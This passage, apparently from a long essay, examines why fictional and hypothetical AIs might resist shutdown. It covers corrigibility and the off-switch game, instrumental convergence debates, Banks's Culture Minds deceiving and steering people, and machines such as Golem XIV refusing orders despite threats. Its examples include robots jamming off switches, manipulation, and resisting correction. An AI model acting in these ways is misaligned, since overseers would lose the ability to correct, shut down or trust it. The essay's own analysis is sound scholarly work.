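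If the robot gets a credit of *C* for being unplugged, it gains by resisting only if (*q* − *r*)(*V* − *C*) is greater than *c*. When *C* equals *V*, the left side is zero. A credit that is too low, such as 4,000, leaves the robot with a reason to jam the switch, since it gains 0.09 × 1,000, or 90, and loses only 5. A credit that is too high, such as 6,000, makes being unplugged better than playing, so the robot might misbehave until its owner pulls the plug. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, pointed out that a machine that doesn't care whether anyone uses the switch also has no reason to keep it working.

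This credit is part of what the robot wants. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro considered giving a machine a revulsion against altering its own code, and predicted that it would treat the revulsion as an obstacle and build another machine to make the changes. The terminator does something similar when it asks Sarah to work the winch. A robot with the credit has no such obstacle to work around, because resisting gains it nothing under its own scoring.

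A third approach makes the machine uncertain about its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. For example, its plan might have an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot disables its switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone and the human stops the plan only if it is bad, the expected value is 8, so the robot benefits from having a working switch.

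This depends on the human judging correctly and on the robot having real doubts about its plan. If the robot were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting anyone interrupt. HAL tells a television interviewer that his series of computers has never made a mistake, and when the evidence points to his own error, he concludes that the humans are wrong. If he had thought he might be mistaken about the antenna, he would have had some reason to let Bowman disconnect him.

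### AM hates people

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), no adjustment of this kind could make the supercomputer AM safe. AM began as a set of military computers that the Americans, Russians and Chinese built to run a world war. It became conscious, killed everyone except five people, and has kept those five alive underground for 109 years to torture them. Ted, the narrator and one of the five, thinks AM hates humans because they gave it a mind but left it trapped in the machinery, unable to go anywhere or do anything worthwhile with its intelligence.

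Colossus and the chess robot would have no use for the five survivors, who can't disconnect AM or stop it from doing anything. AM has to feed them, repair them and prevent them from killing themselves, which would be wasted effort if their suffering were only a means to something else. AM wants their suffering as an end in itself, which is what malice means and is close to what Hume called resentment.

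Ted and another prisoner, Ellen, kill the other three to end their suffering, and Ted then kills Ellen. AM turns Ted, the only one left, into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself. A machine that killed only to protect itself would presumably leave alone anyone who could prove they would never switch it off, but such proof wouldn't help Ted.

Ellison gives AM a grievance, as Shelley does with Frankenstein's creature, but he never explains how a war computer became capable of resentment. Instrumental convergence can explain why a chess-playing machine might jam its own off switch without assuming that the machine has emotions.

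### Does Colossus resemble a dominant male or a company?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human motives onto machines. Answering the website Edge's annual question in 2015, he wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He argues that clever men often want power because humans evolved by competing for status and mates. Intelligence is only the ability to find ways to a goal, so making a machine intelligent doesn't by itself make it want power.

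Pinker is right that some of the stories give machines a desire to dominate. Radius in *R.U.R.* wants to be lord over people, and Colossus tells the world that being dominated by a computer will hurt human pride less than being dominated by other humans, a comparison it doesn't need to make to control missiles. But Omohundro's chess robot jams its off switch without wanting to dominate anyone, and the usual reply to Pinker is that Omohundro's argument never assumed such a desire. Russell made the same point with a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

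Pinker makes a better argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install, so a machine that covered the world in paperclips would be stupid. He also finds it implausible that people brilliant enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, though Forbin does almost exactly that with Colossus.

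A machine can weigh only the goals it has. Colossus weighs a burned town against the risk of war and decides that the town is worth less. It balances conflicting goals perfectly well, but it gives almost no weight to something that people care about a great deal. Whether testing would catch a dangerous machine is harder to answer, because much depends on what real engineers and governments would do. Testing would catch a machine that behaved badly in the test, but it might not catch one like HAL, whose conflict came from an order that the planners added for that mission.

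The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also thinks people are describing something human when they imagine an unstoppable AI, but he thinks it is the corporation. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies pursue their goals with the same single-mindedness and the same disregard for the consequences. He thinks Silicon Valley's executives find it easy to believe in a machine that never considers whether it should stop, because their own companies never do. Both lack what he calls *insight*, the ability to step back and recognise what one is doing. Individual people have it, but markets seldom reward them for using it.

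*Terminator 2* is a good example of this. A company called Cyberdyne Systems is developing Skynet from the remains of the first terminator, without asking where they came from. Its chief engineer, Miles Dyson, shows insight in Chiang's sense when he agrees to destroy his life's work as soon as he understands where it will lead. He has to break into the company's building to do it.

Chiang's diagnosis can't refute Omohundro by itself, because where a fear comes from doesn't show whether it is justified. Corporations could even count as an example of instrumental convergence, since companies selling different things all try to acquire capital and avoid being closed down. Colossus differs from a company, though, in that it needs people for very little and shoots those who refuse its orders. A company needs people to carry out its plans, and some of them, like Dyson, may refuse.

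Chiang poses a more direct challenge when he charges that such a machine lacks insight. If intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals, a machine intelligent enough to conquer the world could also ask why it wanted so many strawberries. Bostrom could accept that and reply that the machine would have to judge its goal by some standard, and if it wants only strawberries, it has no other standard to use.

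### Would most machines resist?

Several philosophers have recently doubted the step from what would be useful to a machine to what it would do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
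- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the first. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The chess robot in the table cares only about chess. If it also disliked deceiving its owner as much as it disliked losing 500 games, it would leave the switch alone.

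The third claim therefore needs a reason to think that machines will have few or no competing values. People worried about this point out that training often rewards the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and instead put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. He replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research, which shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan. But understanding may not be enough, since the humanoids also understood that people objected to them. Researchers have since tested what language models do when someone is about to replace them.

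Some computer scientists have tried to prove that most goals favour staying on. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues compared an agent's options by counting the places each one leads to. In a simplified version, a robot can enter a cupboard, where it stays off for ever, or a house with two rooms, where it can settle in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 go to the cupboard and the two rooms in some order. The cupboard gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the robot does better in the house in the other four.

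Thorstad answers by imagining that the engineers replace the cupboard with Dreamland, a dormitory of four beds that the robot can never leave, where all it does in any bed is count sheep. If six different rewards go to the beds and rooms at random, the best of them is in the dormitory two-thirds of the time. By the same counting, most robots would choose to count sheep forever, and engineers could retire a dangerous machine by telling it about the dormitory. If a clever robot would see that the four beds are much the same, counting places is also a poor guide to what it would do about the cupboard. Thorstad adds that a robot acts on the rewards it has, not on the ones it would have if someone had shuffled them.

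In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, with no outcome more likely to please her than any other. If she has only two options, such as letting people switch her off or resisting, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires that favours resisting has a matching set that favours being switched off.

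Gallow does find some tendencies when Sia has more options or makes a series of decisions. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, to keep her desires as they are, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. He shows that the last tendency can lead her to risk her life, although it resembles a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she is still alive. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette because the safe option leaves her nothing further to decide, so an agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette.

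Gallow's result is strongest against the claim that we can expect a machine to defend itself even if we know nothing about its goals. But the chess robot's goal wasn't picked at random. Someone built it to play chess for years, and most jobs that people give machines require them to be running. Gallow accepts that training a machine for a task may well give it a desire to do that task, but sets the point aside. If training does this, the calculation in the table still applies, though less to short jobs. His example is a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and would lose time if it stopped to gather resources or improve its mind.

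Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It matters for shutdown because people often want to switch a machine off to change its goals. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, since a robot that gives up the goal of winning at chess no longer has that goal to fail at. Omohundro would reply that the robot decides while it still wants to win, and can see that it will win fewer games if it changes.

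Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. A chess robot, for example, might gain more power from a library of openings than from a bank account. Tarsney argues that the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

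Colossus and Skynet control missiles from the start, and HAL controls the crew's air supply, so these stories are set where the prediction that machines will resist being switched off is strongest. A robot in an ordinary chess club has no such power. If it jams its off switch, its owner can call an electrician to disconnect it, and it may never play again.

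## Banks's Minds: power restrained by character and reputation

The Minds in the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks are artificial minds far more intelligent than any human. Nobody could call an electrician to deal with a rebellious Mind, as the owner of a chess robot can. The series runs from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). The Culture is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people who have no money, no laws and no need to work. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across, and others live on starships. A Mind runs each starship and usually each Orbital. Drones, robots about as clever as people, live among the humans as fellow citizens.

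The Minds could do almost anything to the people in their care. Starships don't need humans, and Banks wrote in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that the status of humans on board is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Yet people change sex, take drugs their own glands produce, go rafting on lava and move out when they like. A citizen can tell the local Mind to stop listening, and it apparently does. The Minds mostly leave people free, although Banks gave them nothing like Asimov's Laws. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay for The New Atlantis, remarks that there are no HAL 9000s in these books and also claims, too strongly, that no Mind ever harms a person.

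### What the Minds want

Other AIs have designed nearly all of the Culture's AIs, "within very broad parameters" according to Banks. They design each new mind to want to live, experience things and understand them, and to enjoy existing and thinking. A Mind therefore values survival for its own sake, unlike Omohundro's chess robot.

Nothing on that list concerns kindness. A machine could want to live, explore and understand while treating people as specimens, and a very curious one might want to dissect them. Banks accounts for the Minds' kindness in a passage of *Look to Windward* (2000) that *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) discusses. The narrator points out that anyone building a mind greater than their own would be unwise to make one that loathed them, and adds that the Culture's AIs "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species".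 So the Minds are decent partly because the people who built the first ones were fairly decent, and later designers kept that character.

Experience adds to a Mind's character. In *Excession* (1996), a ship says that its job obliged it to get to know its passengers, and that any mind doing this soon becomes fascinated by people if it wasn't already. It follows their careers and love affairs and gossips about them with other ships. This resembles the practice that Aristotle thought good character required. Fetlińska argues that the Minds look after humans because they share human emotions and a love of stories. That seems right for this ship, though its designers had already made it able to enjoy company.

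### Minds with nothing built in

According to *Look to Windward*, various civilisations have tried to build AIs with none of their makers' morality or assumptions. These "perfect AIs" all Sublime almost at once, meaning they leave the material universe for another form of existence. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, quotes the narrator's remark that the Culture finds this "almost a personal insult".

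A perfect AI doesn't stay to conquer or help anyone. It must be clever enough to see that billions of people are suffering and that it could help them. On Hume's view, that knowledge would move it only if it already cared. In a 2010 email interview published by Roberts (2014), Banks said that the Culture had put off Subliming to make the physical universe a better place, "Subliming ultimately being a selfish act." That is a reason to stay only for a mind that already objects to selfishness.

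The passage doesn't fit Hume perfectly, though. A mind with no wants should do nothing, like the robot in the manga *Pluto* that cannot wake up, but leaving the universe is an action and needs a motive. If the makers had left the AIs' goals to chance, as with Gallow's imaginary agent Sia, different AIs should have wanted different things. Since they all leave, perhaps their makers overlooked a bias, such as curiosity about what lies beyond matter. Or perhaps Subliming is so good that any mind would choose it, in which case very intelligent minds do agree on at least one thing, leaving the universe.

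### Manners instead of laws

The Culture relies on manners instead of laws. Banks says that nobody speaks to people who behave badly or invites them to parties, and that sarcastic anonymous articles about them appear on the information network. The worst crime is murder, which includes destroying an AI's personality. The Culture offers treatment to the killer and assigns him a slap-drone, which follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a champion game-player named Gurgeh explains this to a foreigner who can't believe that the Culture forbids nothing, and adds that people with slap-drones don't get invited to many parties.

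The slap-drone is an external constraint that works whether or not the killer is sorry. It protects other people from him, whereas Williamson's humanoids supervise everyone for their own good. Not being invited to parties restrains him only if he wants to go. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, thinks the drone alone could replace the criminal justice system, because it stops every repeat offence and the prospect of a lifelong escort deters other people. He adds that this removes one of the main reasons for having a state.

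An ordinary drone could hardly stop a Mind, so the opinion of other Minds does much more to restrain it. The best example is the *Grey Area*, a ship in *Excession*. The Culture recognises almost no private property except thought and memory, and it regards reading someone's mind without permission as the worst possible manners. The *Grey Area* does it anyway, searching an old officer's memory for evidence of a genocide and then making him experience his victims' suffering in his dreams. The other ships despise it and call it Meatfucker.

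None of this stops the *Grey Area*. A bad reputation restrains only a mind that cares more about its reputation than about what it would have to give up, and this ship would rather punish killers. The nickname may discourage others from reading people's minds. But most Minds seem to leave people's thoughts alone because they find mind-reading disgusting, not because they worry about their reputations. That disgust is why they insult a ship that does it, and they would presumably refrain even if nobody could find out.

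The Culture has stronger measures for minds that don't care what anyone thinks. Banks says that the way the Culture makes AIs leaves a small number with personality problems, and that these AIs can choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. *the culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay that reads the series against its author's intentions, notes that a few Minds in *Excession* drift so far from the Culture's values that the Culture destroys them. The essay concludes that the established Minds stay in charge through strength and monitoring. Those may explain what happens to a rogue Mind, but they don't explain why rogues are rare, and they can protect people only if most Minds don't want to dominate them.

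### Steering people without reading their minds

The Minds respect private thoughts, but they can still interfere in people's lives in many other ways. The *Sleeper Service*, another ship in *Excession*, blames itself for a couple's break-up. When the Culture needs its help in an emergency, the ship demands in return that the man visit his former lover, who has been living on board for forty years. When she tells the ship that she doesn't want to see him, it protests that it has brought him all this way for her.

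The manipulation in *The Player of Games* is more calculated. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, wants Gurgeh to visit the Empire of Azad, where a very complicated game decides who becomes emperor. Gurgeh is bored at home but reluctant to go. A bitter drone named Mawhrin-Skel, supposedly a reject from Contact's secret service, helps him cheat in a match against a young girl and then blackmails him. Gurgeh goes to Azad and defeats the emperor at the game, and the empire collapses. At the end the reader learns that the blackmail was part of the plan, and that Mawhrin-Skel was also the drone who accompanied Gurgeh to Azad under another name.

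Nobody read Gurgeh's mind, and he agreed to the journey, but only after someone had arranged things so that refusing would ruin him. The usual defence of this is that Azad is a cruel empire and that an invasion would probably have killed far more people. Banks told Roberts that from the beginning he wanted the Culture to be able to prove with statistics that it was generally right to interfere. Statistics might justify bringing down the empire, but they don't show that the Minds had to deceive Gurgeh, who might have gone if they had told him the truth.

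The predictions can also fail. In the backstory of *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly helps a reformer win power among the Chelgrians, who live under a rigid caste system. The lower castes then start a war of revenge, and five billion people die. Jacobs suggests that the Minds can manage people who speak the Culture's language and use its drugs, but are much worse at predicting anyone else. Banks replied to Roberts that nobody gets it right every time, and that the Culture admitted its mistake and would use it to make better predictions. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but a single bad forecast by beings this powerful can do enormous damage even when they mean well.

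The Mind in charge of Masaq', the Orbital where most of the novel takes place, feels guilty about people it killed in an earlier war. It destroyed Orbitals that a few residents had refused to leave, and it made itself watch them die. After carrying this guilt alone for eight hundred years, it decides to end its own life, having made sure that nobody on Masaq' will come to harm. No other Mind has condemned or threatened it, so its guilt is better evidence of conscience than good behaviour in front of other ships would be. Its designers made it want to live, so its decision also shows that the parameters they set can change.

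### Would any clever mind turn out kind?

A common explanation of the Minds is that they are too intelligent to be anything but good, and Banks sometimes encouraged this view. He told Roberts that what people call human values, including empathy and altruism, are more like "sentient values", and that humans might one day invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". In his 1994 essay, he argued that any self-respecting AI would find it mad and, worse, boring to fill the universe with copies of itself.

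But what bores a mind depends on what it enjoys. The Culture's designers give their AIs a desire for new experiences, and a machine without that desire could copy itself for a billion years without getting bored. Banks partly concedes this when he says that such machines occasionally appear in his galaxy, probably by accident. He expects them to lose to minds with wider interests, who would rather adjust their software a little "and make friends". He may be right about which minds would win, but a narrow-minded machine could still be very intelligent.

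The novels also count against the idea that intelligence makes minds agree about ethics. *the culture novels as a dystopia* notes that they contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture with different values. Even the Culture's own Minds disagree in *Excession*, where one group tricks a sadistic species called the Affront into starting a war because it thinks the Culture has a duty to end their cruelty, and other Minds try to stop the plot. If AIs without values leave the universe, there is also a selection effect, because the ones that remain all care about something here. Anyone who studies them may wrongly credit this to their intelligence.

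The philosopher Steve Petersen, who defended robots that enjoy doing laundry, made a more careful argument in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). He was answering Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity while pursuing a goal that takes no account of people. Petersen argues that complex goals are hard to write down in advance, so a machine with such a goal would have to learn what it involved by reasoning about its own goals and looking for the most coherent version of them. It would also have to consider its future selves, which might differ from it a great deal. A superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so its search for coherence could spread to other people's goals. Trying to fit everyone's goals together is a large part of ethics. Petersen thinks the search could spread in this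 way but doesn't claim that it must.

The argument suits the Minds quite well, since they design their own successors and might see themselves as continuous with them. A Humean can accept most of it and still object to the last step. Someone may realise that the line between herself and other people is blurred without caring any more about them, and she might instead care less about her own future. There are also cruel ways to make goals cohere. The humanoids, for example, operated on Sledge when his aims clashed with theirs.

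Petersen could reply that a machine that learned its goals from people would also pick up some concern for them, and that reasoning would then extend that concern. This is plausible, and close to what *Look to Windward* says about AIs taking after their makers. But the result then depends on the teachers. In *Consider Phlebas* the Culture fights the Idirans, who believe that God requires them to conquer other species for their own good. A Mind that learned its values from the Idirans and made those values perfectly coherent might only pursue conquest more consistently.

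### What is left for people to do

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, objects that even perfectly kind Minds would overshadow the Culture's people. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan could have done it without them. *Consider Phlebas* says that the Culture's people justify their comfortable lives through Contact's good works. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do these works faster and better, and asks what happens when there is nobody left to rescue. He argues that life in the Culture needs no such justification if it is good, and that someone should change it if it isn't. He would prefer people to grow gradually into Minds, without superintelligences overshadowing them in the meantime.

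Banks's Culture already allows some of this. In his essay, Banks says that some citizens have their personalities copied into AIs when they die. They also vote, and did so on whether to fight the Idirans. The minority who wanted peace broke away and declared themselves neutral, which suggests that citizens do more than go along with the Minds' decisions. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. Underhill's daughter gave up her music because machines could play better, but plenty of people play the piano without hoping to be the best.

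Yudkowsky's objection is stronger when it concerns power. Banks describes the levers of power in the Culture as "extremely widely distributed, and very short". He also says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers make suggestions. The Minds can be relaxed about freedom because the people they look after, like the Minds themselves, were designed within limits and are unusually easy to live with. Jacobs quotes Banks telling *Wired* in 1996 that people in the Culture are "just too nice", having altered their own genes to make themselves relatively sane and rational.

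Even so, the Culture's citizens don't get everything they want. Jacobs's essay in The New Atlantis describes the scramble for seats at a concert on Masaq'. Anyone can have a flawless simulation of it, but people want to be there in person, so they reinvent a kind of money and trade favours for tickets, even agreeing to go camping with people they can't stand. Jacobs is more troubled by Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service. He compares it with the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", whose misery a whole city accepts because its happiness depends on it. At the end of *Look to Windward*, a Culture assassin tortures an enemy to death with no witnesses. Jacobs wonders whether there is some malice in the Minds after all.

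Banks responded to the general charge by telling Roberts that no downtrodden masses support the Culture, because unfeeling machines do its dirty work. At its worst, he said, the Culture resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of food to the villagers, except that it didn't make them poor. This answers the comparison with Omelas, since the Culture's comfort doesn't depend on anyone's misery, but it doesn't explain the torture.

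Heath explains the Culture's interference differently. He argues that cultures used to spread mainly because they supported strong institutions, as Rome's did. Once technology has dealt with hunger, crime and scarcity, supporting strong institutions no longer gives a culture much advantage, so the culture that spreads is the one that is best at spreading. The Culture spreads through Contact, which makes other societies more like it and gives citizens who have everything else a sense of purpose. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet, except that the Culture makes people want to join.

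Banks denied that Contact tries to turn other civilisations into "miniature versions of the Culture". Heath would call that self-deception, which he thinks helps the Culture spread. But an institution can spread because it gives its members a purpose and still do good, as missionary hospitals did. Heath himself says that standing by while a dictatorship crushes a democracy seems wrong.

His essay also describes Contact working against "carbon fascists", who think that only human experience has any value in itself. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the retired politician Beychae suspects that the Culture wants machines to run every civilisation, and says that fewer people want that. The Minds may be right on both questions, but they are hardly neutral, because they stand to gain from the answers.

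## Astro Boy, Pluto and Golem XIV: motives in Japanese and Polish stories

Banks's Minds are kind partly because the people who built the first ones were fairly kind, whereas the robot boy Atom is kind even though his maker got rid of him. The Japanese cartoonist Osamu Tezuka introduced Atom in 1951 and gave him his own comic, known in English as *Astro Boy*, in 1952. Atom's maker is Dr Tenma, the head of Japan's Ministry of Science. The Comics Journal's *Pluto and Doubling* explains that Tenma builds the robot to replace his dead son. When Tenma realises that Atom will never grow up, he sells him to a circus. Professor Ochanomizu, a gentler scientist, rescues him.

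Like Frankenstein's creature, Tezuka's robot Atom had a maker who abandoned him. The creature turned to murder, but Atom goes to school and saves people, so he evidently lacks the creature's readiness to resent.

### A good robot under bad laws

Atom has seven special powers, including rockets in his feet and the ability to tell good people from bad. On Hume's view, that ability wouldn't make him good, since a burglar could use it to find trusting victims. Atom also has to care about people, and Tezuka shows that he does by having him long for parents, worry about his friends and grieve for robots he has had to fight.

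The robots in Astro Boy's world live under a long legal code. The fan-written encyclopedia TV Tropes lists some of its rules, the first of which is that robots exist to make people happy. Robots may not harm humans, travel abroad without permission, reprogram their assigned gender or, if built as adults, act like children. Asimov's Three Laws all concern safety or usefulness, but rules like the ban on acting like a child keep robots subordinate without protecting anyone.

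Tezuka reportedly disliked Asimov's Laws because they implied that a thinking robot could not be a person. His own first law, that robots exist to make people happy, is open to the same complaint. Few people would say that a child exists to make its parents happy, yet Tenma built Atom for roughly that purpose and threw him out when Atom failed.

The rule against harming people seems to be part of the robots' programming as well as the law. EBSCO's *Astro Boy* describes Atlas, a darker version of Atom whose Omega Factor program lets robots ignore the basic rules against hurting and killing humans. So Atom's gentleness towards people might come from his character or from the rule. His gentleness towards other robots is better evidence of his character, because the rule protects only humans.

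Atom would behave well without the code, so it only humiliates him. In one version of his origin, described on another TV Tropes page, a suspicious businessman funds Tenma's work in return for borrowing the robot for a day. The businessman turns out to be a civil rights activist who wants Atom to see how badly off robots are. In the "Blue Knight" stories of the 1960s, a robot leads a revolt against human cruelty, and Atom eventually joins the robots' side. The government could reply that it can't know robots' motives and that some robots are like Atlas. That is a fair defence of the rule against killing, but not of the travel ban.

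### A mind with billions of people in it

In "The Greatest Robot on Earth", an *Astro Boy* story from 1964–65, a sultan orders a robot called Pluto to destroy the world's seven most powerful robots. Pluto fights because his master tells him to, and he bears his victims no grudge. Naoki Urasawa's manga *Pluto* (2003–2009), which became an animated series in 2023, retells the story as a murder mystery in which hatred motivates the killings.

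Park (2019), in *Futuristic Reflection on the Aftermath of Humanity*, sets out the background. The United States of Thracia accuses Persia of hiding robots of mass destruction. Inspectors find only scrap, but Thracia and its allies invade anyway. Some years later, someone begins killing the inspectors and the seven great robots. Gesicht, a robot detective at Europol and one of the seven, investigates.

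The cause goes back to an experiment before the war. Abullah, a Persian scientist, wanted a very advanced mind to help turn the desert green, and Tenma helped him build one. In the series, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pluto*, they loaded it with 9.9 billion personalities, but it could not choose one or wake up. In the manga, as EBSCO summarises it, the robot holds records of all six billion people on Earth. The dying Abullah's hatred of Thracia finally wakes it. It believes it is Abullah and creates Pluto to take revenge.

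Comic Pusher (2013) describes the sleeping robot as a shell "in perfect balance" until hatred and sadness wake it. The robot does nothing because it has too many wants, unlike most inactive machines in fiction, which have none. It resembles the donkey in an old philosophical example, which starves halfway between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one.

An example with invented numbers may help explain why the emotion would have to be so strong. Suppose the robot averages the wishes of its 9.9 billion personalities and acts only if the average is at least 0.001. Half of them want an action with a strength of 1 and half oppose it equally strongly, so the average is zero. Adding another personality with a wish of strength 1 would barely change the average, and a single new wish would need a strength of about 9.9 million to wake the robot.

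But Tenma could have broken the tie more easily by making the robot choose a personality at random. People break ties all the time, as the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser pointed out in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), for example when a shopper takes one of several identical tins of soup. The shopper, however, already wants soup. A mind that wanted nothing on balance would have no reason of its own to choose at random, so its maker would have to build in the random choice or some wish to get started.

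Some evidence suggests that people need feelings to make decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient with damage to the front of his brain who spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for an appointment. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once. Damasio thought that such patients can reason but lack the feelings that would normally rule options out. This supports part of Urasawa's idea, but the patient was awake and could list his reasons, and he lacked ordinary, mild feeling rather than rage.

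Tenma nevertheless believes that a true artificial mind needs rage. The fan site Tropedia quotes him listing "seething hatred" among the things that foster one. In the series review *Pluto Episodes 4-5*, Loveridge connects this belief to Brau 1589, a robot who killed a human but whose mind is considered perfect. When Ochanomizu tells Atom that nobody found a defect in Brau, Atom asks whether killing is what it means to be human.

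Calling Brau *perfect* could mean that he is a perfect copy of a human mind, or that he is fully intelligent and awake. A perfect copy would need to be able to hate, but it doesn't follow that a mind has to hate to be intelligent or awake. Even the copy would need only the capacity, since plenty of people never hate anyone enough to kill.

### "Nothing comes from hatred"

Gesicht has also killed someone, a man who kidnapped and destroyed the robot child that Gesicht and his wife had adopted. Europol erased his memory of the killing, but he keeps having disturbing dreams. He still feels the hatred but no longer remembers the reason for it. Comic Pusher calls the killing wrong but asks who could blame Gesicht.

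The dead man's brother wants revenge, and Gesicht ends up protecting him. Gesicht later overpowers Pluto and, according to EBSCO, disobeys Europol's order to destroy him. By then Gesicht knows what acting on hatred is like. Soon afterwards, a robot child sent by Abullah kills Gesicht.

Meanwhile, Pluto has left Atom apparently dead. Tenma repairs him, but Atom too fails to wake, so Tenma gives him Gesicht's memories. Atom wakes up full of hatred and nearly kills Pluto. He stops because the memories also contain Gesicht's last thought, which Park translates as "Nothing comes from hatred."

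This is a poor argument against revenge, because an avenger moved by resentment in Hume's sense could agree with Gesicht that revenge is no use for getting anything else and still seek it. Gesicht's words work on Atom because Atom cares about other things and because Gesicht's grief comes with them, so in Hume's terms one passion has overcome another.

Pluto is in a worse position, because the hatred was never really his. He was Sahad, a gentle robot who studied plants and wanted flowers to grow in the desert, until Abullah put his mind into a weapon. He hates what he does and suffers for it. He is much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that someone gave Pluto his hatred on purpose.

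Park concludes that Gesicht shows AI evolving into a new humanity that is ethically superior to people. That is too generous to robots as a group, because Gesicht learned to forgive only after killing a man, and another robot tried to destroy the world.

### Golem XIV loses interest

The sleeping robot in *Pluto* could not wake up because it could have taken on any personality. Golem XIV, a supercomputer invented by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, can also take on any personality, but it is awake and gives lectures. Lem published its story in stages between 1973 and 1981.

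In Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, the American military builds the Golem computers to plan its wars. The engineers give them fixed values, such as the national interest and obedience to the president. They build obedience into the machine's structure, as evolution built the sexual urge into people, rather than teaching it the way people learn ethics, because people can change their opinions but can't simply decide to stop having basic urges. The government tries to discredit a professor who warns that a sufficiently intelligent machine could still question every value it had been given, and would find a way round any order it couldn't openly disobey.

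He turns out to be right. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence, and the authorities have it dismantled. Golem XIV's first job is to help with the annual plans for nuclear attack. It tells the experts that it has no interest in military doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. Honest Annie, a more powerful machine, takes nine months of instruction and then stops answering. Another machine tells Congress that geopolitics is trivial compared with questions about the nature of being. The government has spent $276 billion on machines that prefer philosophy to military work, and it lends the two that survive to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

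In its first lecture, Golem explains where it thinks human values come from. Animals inherit instructions for how to behave, but humans evolved with fewer of them and had to rely on intelligence instead. People had "more freedom than Intelligence", so they invented cultures, which supplied goals and prohibitions. These goals and prohibitions worked as long as people thought they came from gods or spirits. They lost much of their authority once people compared cultures and saw that they had made the rules themselves. Golem compares humans to Robinson Crusoe, who had to manage with whatever he found on the island.

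Golem also thinks evolution is a bad engineer. It argues that organisms exist only to pass on the genetic code and only need to be good enough to do that. It considers the eagle a step down from algae, because algae live directly on sunlight while an eagle depends on mice that depend on plants.

In comments on his official website, Lem says he shares many of Golem's views on humanity's accidental origin, but not its belief that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant. Golem's own lecture gives a reason to side with Lem, because Golem says there that any point at which technical facts turn into ethical ones is arbitrary. If so, the fact that kindness began as a way to fill a gap in human instincts can't show that people would be better off without it.

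Golem has values too. Irving Creve, the fictional scientist who introduces the lectures, says that the only trait it shares with people is a curiosity "which nothing can restrain or destroy". So Golem still has at least one desire after all its questioning, as Hume would have expected. The robot in *Pluto* can do nothing until it has a character, whereas Lem thought that simulating a particular character would limit Golem's mind. Golem can act without one because it is motivated by its curiosity, which is more like one of Hume's calm desires than like hatred.

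### Is indifference a kind of restraint?

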